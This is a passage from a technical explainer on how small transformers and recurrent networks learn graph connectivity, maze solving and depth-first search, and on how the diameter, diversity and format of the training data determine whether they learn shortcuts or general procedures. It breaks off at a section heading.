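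The graph must be large enough to hold the construction's chain, and (7/3) · 3^*L* + 2 vertices are enough for a network with *L* layers. That is 9 vertices for one layer, 23 for two and 65 for three. The failed networks had two layers and graphs of 20 vertices, three too few for the theorem to apply.

In experiments, the limit matched the theorem's, even when weights could be negative. A two-layer disentangled transformer trained on random graphs of 24 vertices was over 99% accurate for pairs up to nine steps apart and unreliable beyond that. With three layers and 64 vertices, the limit was 27 steps. The standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of nine steps, using a slightly looser criterion of 95% accuracy.

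The standard network was reliable at a distance of nine steps on random graphs but failed on two chains of ten vertices, where no distance is longer than that. So measuring accuracy by distance doesn't reveal a shortcut either if the test graphs come from the same generator as the training graphs.

### Splitting the weights into two parts

Vertex numbers are arbitrary, so swapping the numbers of vertices 3 and 5 should swap the corresponding answers and change nothing else. Ye and colleagues require every layer to preserve this symmetry, which tightly constrains the weights.

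The matrix *W* consists of *n*-by-*n* blocks, each with one weight for every pair of vertex numbers. If renumbering the vertices must not matter, the weight for (3, 3) has to equal the weight for (5, 5), and the weight for (3, 7) has to equal the weight for (2, 8). Each block then contains only two different numbers, one on the diagonal and one everywhere else, so it is a multiple of *I* plus a multiple of the all-ones matrix *J*. With one layer and eight vertices, this reduces 256 weights to eight numbers.

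The multiples of *I* and *J* lead to very different computations. For a block that compares two lists of neighbours, the *I* part contributes *A I A*ᵀ = *A*², which counts the vertices that appear in both lists, as matrix powering requires. The *J* part contributes *A J A*ᵀ. Because *J* sums each list and discards which vertices were on it, the result is the product of the two lists' lengths, which are the vertices' degrees (counting each vertex's edge to itself). In later layers, the *J* part instead multiplies counts of longer walks, which are a kind of extended degree.

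The test graphs show the difference clearly:

| Two vertices | Vertices in both lists | Product of degrees |
|---|---|---|
| In the same clique of ten | 10 | 100 |
| In different cliques of ten | 0 | 100 |
| Next to each other in the middle of a chain | 2 | 9 |
| In the middle of different chains | 0 | 9 |

Counting degrees doesn't determine whether two vertices are connected, even though it often gives the right answer on sparse random graphs.

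Ye and colleagues checked whether this split also describes networks not forced to be symmetric. They trained a one-layer disentangled transformer from random weights on 4,096 graphs of eight vertices, with an edge probability of 0.2. The learned weights were close to a sum of the two parts, and deeper networks behaved similarly.

### Why hard graphs reward degree counting

Training changes a weight according to its effect on the loss. Ye, Fu and colleagues, in *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?*, the first version of the paper, write out this effect for the degree-counting part. The network turns each score *z* into a probability *φ* = 1 − *e*^(−*αz*) that the pair is connected, where *α* is a positive constant. Let *D* be the amount by which a little more degree counting raises the pair's score. The slope of the loss is then

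*α* · average of [ sum of *D* over separate pairs − sum of *D*(1 − *φ*)/*φ* over connected pairs ]

If the slope is positive, training reduces degree counting, and if it is negative, training increases it. The first sum is a penalty, because raising the score of a separate pair is always a mistake. The second sum rewards raising the scores of connected pairs, with more weight on pairs to which the network currently assigns a low probability. A connected pair with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of only about 0.01, one with 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one with 0.01 has a weight of 99.

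This explains the two phases that Ye and colleagues observed. In the first phase, the network gives nearly all connected pairs too low a probability, so the reward is large and both parts of the weights grow. This phase lasted about 200 of the 10,000 training steps in the one-layer experiment. Once the easy pairs have probabilities near 1, their reward disappears, and the outcome depends on which pairs are left.

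If all the graphs are within capacity, matrix powering can raise the score of every connected pair, so little reward remains for degree counting. Disconnected graphs still penalize degree counting, so it shrinks. A connected graph beyond capacity has no disconnected pairs and therefore no penalty, but matrix powering can't reach its most distant pairs. Degree counting can raise the scores of those pairs, so training strengthens it.

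Most random graphs on 20 vertices with an edge probability of 0.08 don't fit the second case, because very few are connected. On average, about four vertices have no edges. But the formula applies pair by pair, so a hard pair can have the same effect in a disconnected graph. In a graph made up of a chain of eleven vertices and nine vertices without edges, one pair, the two ends of the chain, is ten steps apart and beyond the capacity of two layers. Another 135 pairs have no path between them. Suppose degree counting would raise all the scores equally and the network has already learned the other connected pairs. If it gives the two ends a probability of 0.005, that pair counts for 199 and outweighs all 135 unconnected pairs combined.

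### What the proof assumes

The training theorem covers gradient descent on the average loss over all random graphs, rather than on batches of samples. It assumes that the weights start symmetric and never go negative, that there is a nonzero chance of disconnected graphs, and that the loss includes a small term discouraging large weights. Under these assumptions, training approaches points where no small permitted change to the weights would lower the loss. If the penalty for degree counting outweighs the reward at such a point, the degree-counting part of the weights is exactly zero.

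Ye and colleagues assume that the penalty is larger at the end of training and don't derive this from the proportion of hard graphs. The assumption is reasonable when every graph is within capacity but doubtful when some aren't, because matrix powering alone gives a connected pair beyond capacity a score of zero. The original loss would then be infinite, so they add a small floor *ε* to the probability. The pair still counts for (1 − *ε*)/*ε*, which is 999 if *ε* is 0.001, so even rare hard pairs could keep some degree counting in the network. The theorem gives the direction of the data's effect but not the number of hard graphs that training can tolerate.

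### Training only on graphs within capacity

The remedy is therefore to remove every training graph whose diameter exceeds the network's capacity. In the one-layer experiment, this meant a maximum diameter of 3. Ye and colleagues measured the effect by calculating each part's share of the total squared size of the weights. With the restriction, the matrix-powering part's share rose to nearly 100%, and the degree-counting part never became established.

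They then varied the maximum diameter and the edge probability, still using one-layer networks and eight-vertex graphs, and tested the networks on pairs of separate chains of length 2 or 3.

- **Maximum diameter 2.** The network learned to solve the shorter chains but failed on the longer ones.
- **Maximum diameter 3.** It did well on both, at least for edge probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.32.
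- **Maximum diameter 4.** It struggled with both.

The training graphs should therefore include diameters up to the network's limit but none beyond it. When the maximum diameter in training was 2, the network failed on longer problems. Ye and colleagues attribute this to transformers' general difficulty with problems longer than those in training, but their theory doesn't clearly predict it. With nonnegative weights, a network can produce *A*³, which reaches three steps, by comparing two lists of neighbours. This also helps on graphs of diameter 2 and never wrongly connects two separate pieces. The experiments allowed negative weights, which may be why the network stopped short. Whatever the cause, getting rid of degree counting is not enough to give a network its full reach.

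A few training graphs beyond capacity did no harm. When Ye and colleagues gradually added such graphs to the training data, the simplified network kept perfect accuracy on two chains as long as matrix powering made up more than roughly 90% of the weights by the same measure. Below that, accuracy on individual pairs fell in proportion. They conclude that training can tolerate some share of vertex pairs beyond capacity, but they give no general figure. A small remnant of degree counting seems harmless if it is too weak to change any answers.

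The remedy also worked on the standard two-layer transformer that had failed at the start. Ye and colleagues retrained it only on random 20-vertex graphs with a diameter of at most 9. The retrained network generalized to two chains of ten vertices, while the one trained on all the graphs still did not. The restriction also improved results on two cliques, which is stronger evidence against the shortcut. Vertices in the same clique are all one step apart, so the network can't have improved there simply by getting better at long distances.

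### Few hard graphs, and deeper networks that still fail

Ye and colleagues attribute the original failure to too many training graphs beyond capacity, but at most 18% of the graphs were beyond it, and probably far fewer. A graph with a diameter above 9 must contain a shortest path of exactly ten edges. There are about 3.4 × 10^12 possible chains of eleven vertices among 20, and each is a shortest path with a probability of at most 5.3 × 10^−14. (All ten edges must be present, no other edge may join two vertices of the chain, and none of the remaining nine vertices may provide a shorter detour.) Multiplying the two gives the 18% bound. A similar calculation puts the share of vertex pairs beyond capacity at no more than about 0.12%.

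This doesn't contradict the explanation. Removing these graphs did fix the network, and the reward formula shows how a few badly underrated pairs can outweigh many others. But the standard transformer seems to tolerate far fewer such graphs than the experiment with mixed graphs might suggest. That experiment used the simplified network, whose tolerance may not carry over.

The deeper standard transformers, which also failed when trained on unrestricted data, are harder to explain. With three layers, the capacity is 27, and a graph of 20 vertices can't have a diameter above 19. Every training graph was therefore within capacity, which suggests the network should have learned to search. According to the paper, a network also needs graphs exactly at its capacity, which 20 vertices can't provide for three layers. In the one-layer experiment, though, the network trained on graphs that were too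 easy could still handle the distances it had seen. Two chains of ten require at most nine steps, which do occur in the training data, and two cliques require only one.

Distances of eight or nine steps may have been too rare to learn from, or a standard transformer with spare layers may find shortcuts that the theory doesn't include. Training three-layer networks on graphs with diameters spread evenly up to 27 would help decide between these explanations. Until then, the safest reading is that hard graphs are one cause of the shortcut, and that removing them is known to prevent it only when the limit matches the depth of a shallow network.

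The remedy also has a drawback. A network that only multiplies matrices will label two vertices twelve steps apart as unconnected if its capacity is nine. It misses distant pairs that degree counting would sometimes get right, but it never labels vertices in separate pieces of a graph as connected. Huang and colleagues also leave out hard problems at first, then add them in stages as the network improves. More training can't raise the limit set by a network's depth, however.

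### Ordinary transformers and other graphs

No one has proved the training result for an ordinary transformer. Even the standard networks in these experiments are somewhat unusual. They have one attention head per layer, compute attention weights with ReLU instead of the usual method, and receive a whole row of the adjacency matrix in each token. A language model reading a shuffled list of edges would first have to collect each vertex's neighbours from scattered tokens, which would use at least some of its layers. Its capacity, and so the right cutoff for its training graphs, would be different.

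Directed graphs also change the capacity. The tripling relies on *A A*ᵀ equalling *A*², which requires every edge to run both ways. If the only edges are 1→3 and 2→3, vertices 1 and 2 both list 3 as a neighbour, so *A A*ᵀ links them although neither can reach the other. To avoid this, the simplified network would have to match one vertex's list of neighbours with another vertex's own label. One layer would then get no further than *A*², so the reach would double instead of tripling, as in path merging. The cutoff for a three-layer network would fall from 27 to 8 unless the input also listed the edges in reverse.

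Diameter may not be the right measure of difficulty for some families of graphs. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) considers networks that learn a single directed graph during training and then receive only a start and a goal. On a grid, such a network could store a position for each vertex and compare coordinates to decide whether a path exists, however long that path is. The paper hypothesizes that this is easier for grids with few dimensions. Separate chains are also a problem here, because positions on a single line can't show both the order within each chain and the lack of any path between chains. These networks memorize one graph rather than search a new one, so this doesn't conflict with the capacity theorem, but restricting diameter would be of little use in this setting.

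In one setting, very easy training problems are enough. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies networks that explore a hidden tree one move at a time. It proves that after training only on trees of depth 1, success falls exponentially as the trees get deeper, but after further training on depth 2, the network can search deeper trees. The network can take more moves on a deeper tree, so it doesn't need a longer reach within a single forward pass. Ma and Sojoudi likewise prove that training can teach a network to write out a search step by step, but their proof fixes the first layer and uses a specially symmetric set of training problems. They name training all the layers together on a broader range of graphs as the next step, and much the same work remains for the connectivity proofs.

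## Varied positions and varied mazes

Ye and colleagues discouraged a shortcut by leaving some graphs out of the training data. Adding variety can also do this, but researchers use "diversity" for at least three changes to a training set: adding more problems from the same generator, adding new structures (such as mazes with loops alongside mazes without them), and placing the same structure at different positions in the input. Varying the positions led small transformers to learn a general rule even though a shortcut still fitted every training example. Varying the mazes had a more mixed effect.

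### Copying what came next

An induction head is an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traces this process through two layers. In the first layer, each token receives the identity of the token before it. In the second, the current token attends to positions whose previous token matches it, and the head copies the token at those positions.

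Following an edge in a listed graph requires the same operation. Suppose the input lists the edges 3→7, 7→2 and 5→4, and the path so far ends at 7. The network has to find the 7 that begins an edge, ignoring the 7 that ends 3→7, and copy the 2 after it. The simplest induction head would not distinguish between the two 7s.

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a task that needs just one such lookup. Each sequence contains a trigger token twice, surrounded by filler, and the network must output the token that followed the first trigger. In this example the trigger is 7 and the answer is 2:

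k, p, m, 7, 2, q, s, r, 7

In the training data, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. If the second trigger is at position *T*, the answer is therefore always at the midpoint, (*T* + 1)/2. In the example, each gap is three tokens long and the answer is at position 5. A network that copies the token at the midpoint gets every training sequence right without looking for the trigger.

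The out-of-distribution test keeps the length and moves the first trigger together with its answer:

p, 7, 2, k, m, q, s, r, 7

An induction head still gives 2, but the midpoint rule gives m.

The midpoint rule is right for any gap as long as the two stretches of filler are equal, so training with many different gaps can at most make this shortcut harder to learn. The balanced distribution of Saparov and colleagues, by contrast, includes graphs on which the known shortcuts fail.

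### The max-sum ratio

The midpoint rule consists of separate links between positions, one for each gap. A gap of 3 needs a link from position 9 to position 5, and a gap of 4 needs one from position 11 to position 6. A training sequence strengthens only the link for its own gap, but every sequence with the trigger 7 strengthens the same induction link, from 7 to whatever comes after an earlier 7. Varying the gaps therefore divides the training signal for the shortcut among many links without dividing the signal for the induction head.

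Longer sequences strengthen both kinds of link less, because attention starts out spread evenly over all the tokens and each gets a smaller share. A gap of ℓ that occurs with probability *q*<sub>ℓ</sub> contributes roughly *q*<sub>ℓ</sub>/ℓ. Kawata and colleagues compare the strongest positional link with the induction link, which collects the contributions from every gap:

max-sum ratio = (largest *q*<sub>ℓ</sub>/ℓ) / (sum of all *q*<sub>ℓ</sub>/ℓ)

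If gaps of 3 and 4 are equally common, the contributions are 1/6 and 1/8. The ratio is 1/6 divided by 7/24, or about 0.57. Other distributions give these values:

| Gaps in training | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 |
| 3 to 8, equally common | 0.27 |
| 10 to 15, equally common | 0.20 |
| 1 to 4, equally common | 0.48 |
| 1 to 4, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.25 |

A lower ratio means more diversity. The ratio falls when the range of gaps widens, and also when the number of gaps stays the same but the gaps get longer, because they then contribute more equally.

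Kawata and colleagues prove that the ratio determines which rule the network learns. Below a threshold, the trained network answers correctly wherever the first trigger appears. Above a second threshold, it fails on some sequences. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of different trigger tokens, up to constants the theorem doesn't specify. More triggers make the general rule harder to learn because each trigger needs its own induction link and appears in only a share of the training sequences, whereas all triggers strengthen the same positional links.

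The ratio also shows that adding gaps evenly can waste computation. With four triggers and a threshold of exactly 1/4, equally common gaps starting at 1 would have to run to 31, while gaps starting at 4 would only have to run to 10. The option in the last row of the table, where the probability rises in proportion to the gap, needs the least computation. Because the computation for attention grows with the square of the length, Kawata and colleagues measure it by the average squared gap, which is 336, 53 and 10 for these three options. This measure ignores how many training sequences each option needs.

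The proof covers a one-layer network whose input already includes each token's predecessor, which a first layer would otherwise have to supply. It assumes that each of the network's two weight matrices is trained in one large step. Real training takes many small steps, so the experiments matter more than usual.

### What the trained networks copied

Kawata and colleagues first trained the one-layer network on 8,192 sequences, with the shortest and longest gaps set anywhere from 3 to 15. They tested it on 1,024 sequences with the first trigger moved. Accuracy tended to rise as the range of gaps widened, and with more triggers the network needed a wider range to reach the same accuracy, as the theorem predicts.

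Both the wrong answers and the weights suggested that networks trained on a narrow range had learned the shortcut. These networks often output the token at the midpoint. Others copied from the position that was correct for the shortest training gap, even in longer sequences. This fits the theory, because the shortest gap usually has the strongest link. Both errors became rarer as the range widened. In a network trained only on gaps of 3, the link from position 9 to position 5 was much stronger than the induction link. With gaps from 3 to 8, each positional link was weaker and the induction link dominated.

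They then trained an ordinary three-layer transformer on 32,768 sequences with a single trigger each. This model had to learn to identify each token's predecessor. Wider ranges again improved accuracy and reduced both kinds of error, but more gradually. They stopped each run once it passed 90% accuracy on held-out sequences with equal gaps, so the results show which rule the network learned first, but not whether it would have kept that rule with more training.

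Frydenlund's path-star graphs offered a similar positional cue when the edges of each arm stayed together. Shuffling the edges is a stronger remedy than varying the gap, because position no longer predicts the answer. But shuffling doesn't guarantee that the network learns to search, because path-finding requires chaining several lookups, whereas the trigger task needs only one.

### Mazes without loops

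A maze is a graph in which the open cells are vertices and edges join neighbouring cells. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested networks that other groups had trained to solve mazes. These networks, which are not transformers, take a picture of the maze and apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so they can run for more rounds on a larger maze. DT-Net, a recurrent network, runs for a chosen number of rounds. PI-Net, an implicit network, is meant to run until another round would no longer change its state.

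Both had trained on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 pixels, enough for 25 cells and the passages between them. None of the mazes had a loop, and the start was always a dead end. DT-Net nevertheless solved every test maze of this type up to 99 by 99 when it ran for 3,000 rounds.

DT-Net's behaviour closely matched dead-end filling, a simple method that repeatedly fills in every cell with only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, until no such cell is left. In a maze without loops, only the path remains. Loops are never filled in, because each of their cells always has at least two open neighbours. DT-Net also left loops in its answers. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including the wrong answers.

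Dead-end filling is hard to class as either search or a shortcut. It works on mazes of any size, but only if they have no loops, as in the training data. DT-Net didn't follow this method exactly. When the start no longer had to be a dead end, its accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, though dead-end filling would have solved them all. PI-Net's accuracy fell only to 94%. Extra rounds didn't help, so the networks had apparently come to rely partly on the start being a dead end.

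### Adding loops to the training mazes

Knutson and colleagues tested whether more varied mazes would help by training new networks on 9 by 9 mazes with loops. They used DT-Net's design and a simpler implicit network called IT-Net. Their generator made a loop-free maze, then opened each remaining wall between neighbouring cells with a set probability, called percolation. Each training run used 100,000 mazes, a tenth of which they held back for validation.

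Raising percolation from 0 to 0.01 greatly increased average accuracy over test mazes of different sizes and percolation values, especially for DT-Net. The researchers describe the share of mazes with loops as tiny, but it is about 15% for mazes of 25 cells, because a loop-free maze of that size has 16 walls that each have a 1% chance of opening. Dead-end filling would still solve the other 85%, yet training moved away from it. A network can therefore stop relying on a regularity that still holds in most of its training data.

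As training percolation rose, the networks solved more mazes overall but extrapolated less well to larger ones. DT-Net trained on loop-free mazes still solved large loop-free mazes perfectly. Knutson and colleagues could not match the new networks' answers to any known algorithm, and performance fell as the test mazes differed more from the training mazes in size or percolation. They suggest that DT-Net switched to an approximate version of a different kind of procedure.

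One possible reason is that loops make the problem harder as well as more varied. A loop-free maze has only one path, while a maze with loops may have several, and the network must find a shortest one. Mazes of 25 cells provide little practice at comparing long routes. Large mazes also contain more loops at the same percolation, averaging 5.8 in a 49 by 49 maze and 0.16 in a 9 by 9 one. Training on mazes that vary in both size and loops would test this explanation.

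### Transformers and unfamiliar mazes

Some transformer studies keep the mazes the same and change the training. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, for example, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) raised accuracy on 20 by 20 mazes from 20.6% to 100% by hiding random parts of the sequence and training the network to fill them in. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) varied the mazes. They trained two transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. One training set used Wilson's algorithm, which produces loop-free mazes, and the other placed walls at random, which allows loops. The networks wrote out the steps of a search before giving the path, so they did not have to find it in a single forward pass.

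The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes of each type for which they gave a valid path, even if it wasn't the shortest.

| Trained on | Wilson, no loops | Kruskal, no loops | Depth-first, no loops | Drunkard's walk, loops allowed | Random walls, loops allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random walls | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |

The network trained on loop-free mazes failed on every maze from the two generators that allow loops. The network trained on random walls transferred in both directions, though it was less accurate on loop-free mazes. A second run with random walls gave broadly similar results.

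Loops may not be the whole reason, because the generators also differ in layout. Wilson mazes have one-cell-wide corridors on a regular lattice, while the other two generators can produce open areas. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes paired only with their solutions. It solved 61.5% of the drunkard's-walk mazes and 0.2% of the random-wall mazes. Both types allow loops, so loops alone can't explain the difference, although this model may have seen mazes in pretraining. A cleaner test would follow Knutson and colleagues by opening a few walls in the Wilson mazes used to train a transformer.

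### When more samples don't help

A large training set can still lack the variety a network needs. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on a million 4 by 4 grids with randomly named cells. Each input described a walk that visited all 16 cells exactly once, and the network had to output a shortest path between two of them. It scored 100% on new grids described this way, but 0% when the walk had any other length.

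They then fine-tuned it on random walks of 10 to 50 steps, which varied both the shape of the description and the positions of the cells in the input. Accuracy rose above 97% over that range of lengths, and the network solved 42% of problems on 5 by 5 grids. However, erasing the direction words inside the network at different layers showed that it still depended on them throughout. Fine-tuning made the old procedure work on more mazes without replacing it. A network trained on random walks from the start might have learned a different procedure.

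In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) pretrained eight-layer transformers on random walks over several grid maps, then trained them to write shortest paths on one map. With a small training set, using a different start and goal in every example gave 94% accuracy on the other maps, while using fewer pairs with 32 solutions each gave 82%. The gain from adding pairs soon levelled off, and hundreds of thousands more made almost no difference. On paths longer than those in training, accuracy was 77% at 21 to 30 steps and 53% at 31 to 40, and improving it required slightly longer training examples. The networks had already learned the other maps' connections in pretraining, so the 94% doesn't show that they could search a new map.

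Gibson and colleagues separated samples from structures more strictly by training two-layer transformers to predict sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can identify which chain produced a sequence and use the probabilities it memorized for that chain, or it can use an induction head to count what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. New sequences from the same chains don't rule out memorization, but adding chains makes it harder. With few chains, the networks memorized them. Above a certain number, they formed induction heads, which also worked on new chains. Just above that number, however, this general method was temporary, and the networks memorized the chains with further training. It lasted only with many more chains, probably because the networks could no longer store them all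 reliably.

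## Training on written-out depth-first search

Most of the networks described so far had to choose their next move in a single forward pass. A network that writes out its search can enter a wrong branch, reach a dead end and backtrack, so each pass has much less to compute. Two theoretical papers from 2026 prove that a network can then learn, from very narrow training data, a search that works on far more varied problems. Both proofs simplify the network, though, and when Saparov and colleagues trained ordinary small transformers to continue a written search, learning still got harder as the graphs grew.

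### What one pass has to do

When depth-first search reaches the end of a branch, it backtracks one step at a time until it finds another branch to try. On a graph with cycles, it also needs a record of the vertices it has visited. Take a graph with the edges 1→2, 2→3, 3→1, 1→4, 4→3 and 4→5. The start is 1 and the goal is 5. A search that happens to try 2 before 4 proceeds like this:

| Written so far | Unvisited children of the last vertex | Vertex to return to | Next vertex |
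|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4 | none | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | none | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 2 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | none | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The record stops the search from following the edge 3→1 around the cycle and from later re-entering 3 from 4. Removing the detour leaves the path 1, 4, 5.

Every row follows the same rule, which is to move to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise go back. A network can apply this rule using only the edges at the current vertex and the text written so far, so it doesn't need more layers as the distance to the goal grows. It can move to 2 first and then go back, whereas a network that has to name the next vertex on the path must rule out 2 in advance.

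Writing out the search makes the output longer. The search crosses each edge it uses at most twice, once in each direction, and crosses the edges of the final path only once. If the start can reach *n* vertices, itself included, and the final path has *D* edges, the search takes at most 2(*n* − 1) − *D* moves. In the example, this limit is 2 × 4 − 2 = 6, and the search took 6 moves.

### Searchformer

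Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta had already found, in *Beyond A\** (2024), that training on written-out searches helps when training problems are scarce. They trained transformers from scratch to write out A\* search, which always continues from the vertex with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance left. Each training sequence listed every vertex that A\* added to its frontier or finished with, along with both distances, and ended with an optimal plan. They trained other transformers on only the plans for the same problems.

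On mazes, the plan-only networks did much worse with 100,000 training problems or fewer, while the search-trained networks stayed fairly accurate. A search-trained network with 15 million parameters beat a plan-only one with 175 million. On more than 90% of test mazes, the search-trained networks wrote thousands of tokens without an error. The advantage was smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks. At 175 million parameters, search training raised the share of optimal solutions from 90.0% to 93.2%, but both networks found a valid plan for about 95% of the puzzles.

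The written searches made the training sequences 10 to 100 times longer, so training on fewer problems did not necessarily take less computation. To shorten the searches, Lehnert and colleagues had a 45-million-parameter network write 32 searches for each training puzzle, kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, and trained the network further on the searches they kept. After three rounds, the network, called Searchformer, used 26.8% fewer search steps than A\* on the puzzles it solved optimally.

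### Continuing a search on balanced data

Saparov and colleagues gave each network a list of edges and the vertices visited so far, and trained it to output the next vertex of a depth-first search. Unlike the table above, their format leaves out the return moves. After 1, 2, 3, the correct output is 4, so the network has to determine in a single pass that 3 and 2 have no unvisited children and that 1 still has one. The *backtrack distance* is the number of visited vertices that the search has to back out of, which is 2 here.

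Long backtracks, like long lookaheads, are very rare in naive random graphs, so the researchers made all backtrack distances equally common. For a distance of *B*, their generator starts with a naive graph, in which edges run only from earlier vertices to later ones. It marks the last *B* vertices as visited, puts the start and the goal among the earlier ones, and adds edges from the start where they are needed for the search to reach every vertex. No edge leads from the visited group back to the earlier vertices, so the next step has to return to a child of the start.

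Three-layer networks learned this task at every graph size the researchers tried, which supports the idea that a written search needs only a fixed number of layers. The task still became harder for them as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 35 vertices, larger networks learned from fewer examples but needed more computation in total, because each example took much more.

A simpler change to the data, inserting a random number of blank tokens between the visited vertices without changing the graphs, also taught networks to backtrack further. A seven-layer network trained this way handled long backtracks more reliably than one trained without the blanks. A likely reason is that these networks represent each input position separately, and short records give them little practice at reading a vertex far from the end. The blanks provide that practice, much as varied gaps did in Kawata and colleagues'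 trigger task. The blanks did not make larger graphs easier to learn.

Saparov and colleagues also tried *selection-inference*, which splits each step into two passes. In the selection pass, the network picks any visited vertex that has an unvisited child, so the search doesn't have to go depth-first. In the inference pass, it receives that vertex and names one of its unvisited children. The generator balances the frontier size (the number of visited vertices with unvisited children) and the branch count (the number of children of the chosen vertex). Once the search has visited vertices 1, 2 and 3 in the example, the frontier size is 1, because only vertex 1 still has an unvisited child, and its branch count is 2.

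Four-layer networks struggled more as the graphs grew, and larger networks learned no more easily on graphs of up to 45 vertices. The researchers report that the networks performed selection well but inference poorly on large graphs. This is odd because inference seems easier, requiring only the edges leaving one given vertex and a check against the record. Saparov and colleagues conclude that writing out steps does not overcome the difficulty of larger graphs. Their selection-inference results support this more clearly than their depth-first results, where the networks did learn every graph size.

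### Why the record is hard to use

Transformers may find it hard to learn to check a written record of their search. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer decoders to write out the order in which a search visits random trees of 20 vertices. The decoders took much longer to learn depth-first order than breadth-first order. To leave a vertex in a depth-first search, a network has to confirm that it has visited all the children, whose names may be scattered across the text. If it finds each of *k* children with probability *r*, it finds them all with probability *r*^*k*. With *r* = 0.99, that probability is 96% for four children and 53% for 64.

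Accuracy followed this formula closely on trees with one root and *k* leaves. Listing the visited children again at every return raised accuracy to nearly 100% for every *k* up to 128, but lengthened the text from 455 tokens to 7,402 with 64 children. Networks trained without the lists also passed 99% with 64 children, but they needed about 20 passes through the data instead of fewer than 10. So at that size, the scattered record mainly slowed learning. It could be part of the reason Saparov and colleagues' networks struggled on large graphs, where there is more to check.

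A written search can also contain a shortcut. Phua and colleagues trained six-layer networks on the steps of programs that solve problems by backtracking, such as colouring a graph so that neighbours always differ. An ordinary program worked out the consequences of each choice, and the network decided what to try next and when to backtrack. Each step described the current state, which is all that the decision to backtrack depends on, yet the networks' decisions also depended on how the search had reached that state. Blocking attention to earlier steps removed this dependence and raised the share of problems solved from 69.9% to 98.3% on graphs of 30 vertices, and from 0.2% to 96.2% on graphs of 50. In path-finding, each step would also have to repeat the list of visited vertices, because they are part of the state.

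### A forward head and a backtracking head

Ma and Sojoudi write out every return, as in the table. They prove that a two-layer transformer can continue any valid depth-first search in this format. In the first layer, each token copies the token before it, so the end vertex of an edge also holds the edge's start vertex, and each vertex in the written search also holds the one before it.

The second layer has two attention heads, which score the possible next vertices:

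- **The forward head** gives 2 points to every vertex that an edge from the current vertex enters. It takes away 2 points for each time a vertex appears in the written search.
- **The backtracking head** looks at the written moves into and out of the current vertex. It gives 1 point to the vertex at the other end of each move in, and takes 1 point from the vertex at the other end of each move out.

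Each head's negative totals count as zero. After the sequence 1, 2, 3, 2, the search is at vertex 2. The forward head gives vertex 3 two points for the edge 2→3, then subtracts them because 3 has already appeared. The backtracking head subtracts a point from 3 for the move out of it and adds it back for the move into it. Only vertex 1 still has a point, so the search goes back to 1. After 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 4, vertex 1 again has one point, but vertex 5 has two, so the search moves forward to 5.

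Ma and Sojoudi prove that a single layer can do this only if the product of its number of heads, width and numerical precision grows at least in proportion to the number of edges, which can be about *N*² in a graph of *N* vertices. With two layers, a product of about *N* log *N* is enough.

### One training graph with random numbering

Suitable weights therefore exist, and Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find the second layer's attention weights. Every graph in their training set has the same shape, and only the vertex numbering changes. In their experiments, the graph has 16 vertices, with a chain 15→14→13→1 and an edge from 1 to each of the vertices 2 to 9. The goal is vertex 16, which has no edges, so the search always fails. Training covers 18 moves, in which the search goes from 13 to 1, visits the eight children one at a time, returns to 1 after each, and then goes back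 to 13.

The theorem still covers every directed graph with the same number of vertices, including graphs with cycles, and every valid depth-first search on them. Any unvisited child counts as a correct next step, since the search may visit children in any order. The worst-case loss shrinks at least as fast as *t*^(−(*N*−1)/*N*), where *t* is the training time and *N* is the number of vertices. With 16 vertices, training ten times as long reduces this bound by a factor of about 8.7.

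Random numbering makes this possible because, averaged over all numberings, training preserves the symmetry that Ye and colleagues required of their weights. A matrix that starts with one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else therefore keeps that form. The second layer has four trainable matrices of 256 weights each, so training then has to set eight numbers, two per matrix, instead of 1,024.

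One of the eight numbers is a degree-counting weight, which raises a vertex's score according to its number of incoming edges, wherever they come from. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, training on pairs of vertices beyond the network's reach increased such a weight. The single training graph here never does. None of its vertices has more than one incoming edge, so the weight adds nothing to the score of a correct child. When the search should return from a leaf, the weight wrongly raises the scores of the unvisited leaves. Training therefore reduces it to exactly zero early on.

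Ma and Sojoudi tested the result on 64,325 search states from 300 random directed graphs with 16 vertices, many of them with cycles or edges from a vertex to itself. The loss fell at the predicted rates. When they followed the eight numbers directly, most states had the right answer from a training time of about 40, but some took until about 20,000. The slow cases were vertices with an edge back to the vertex the search had come from. Both heads can give points to that earlier vertex, so it competes with the unvisited children. The training graph contains no such edge, so the new graphs exposed a weakness that longer training removed.

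### From depth 1 to depth 2

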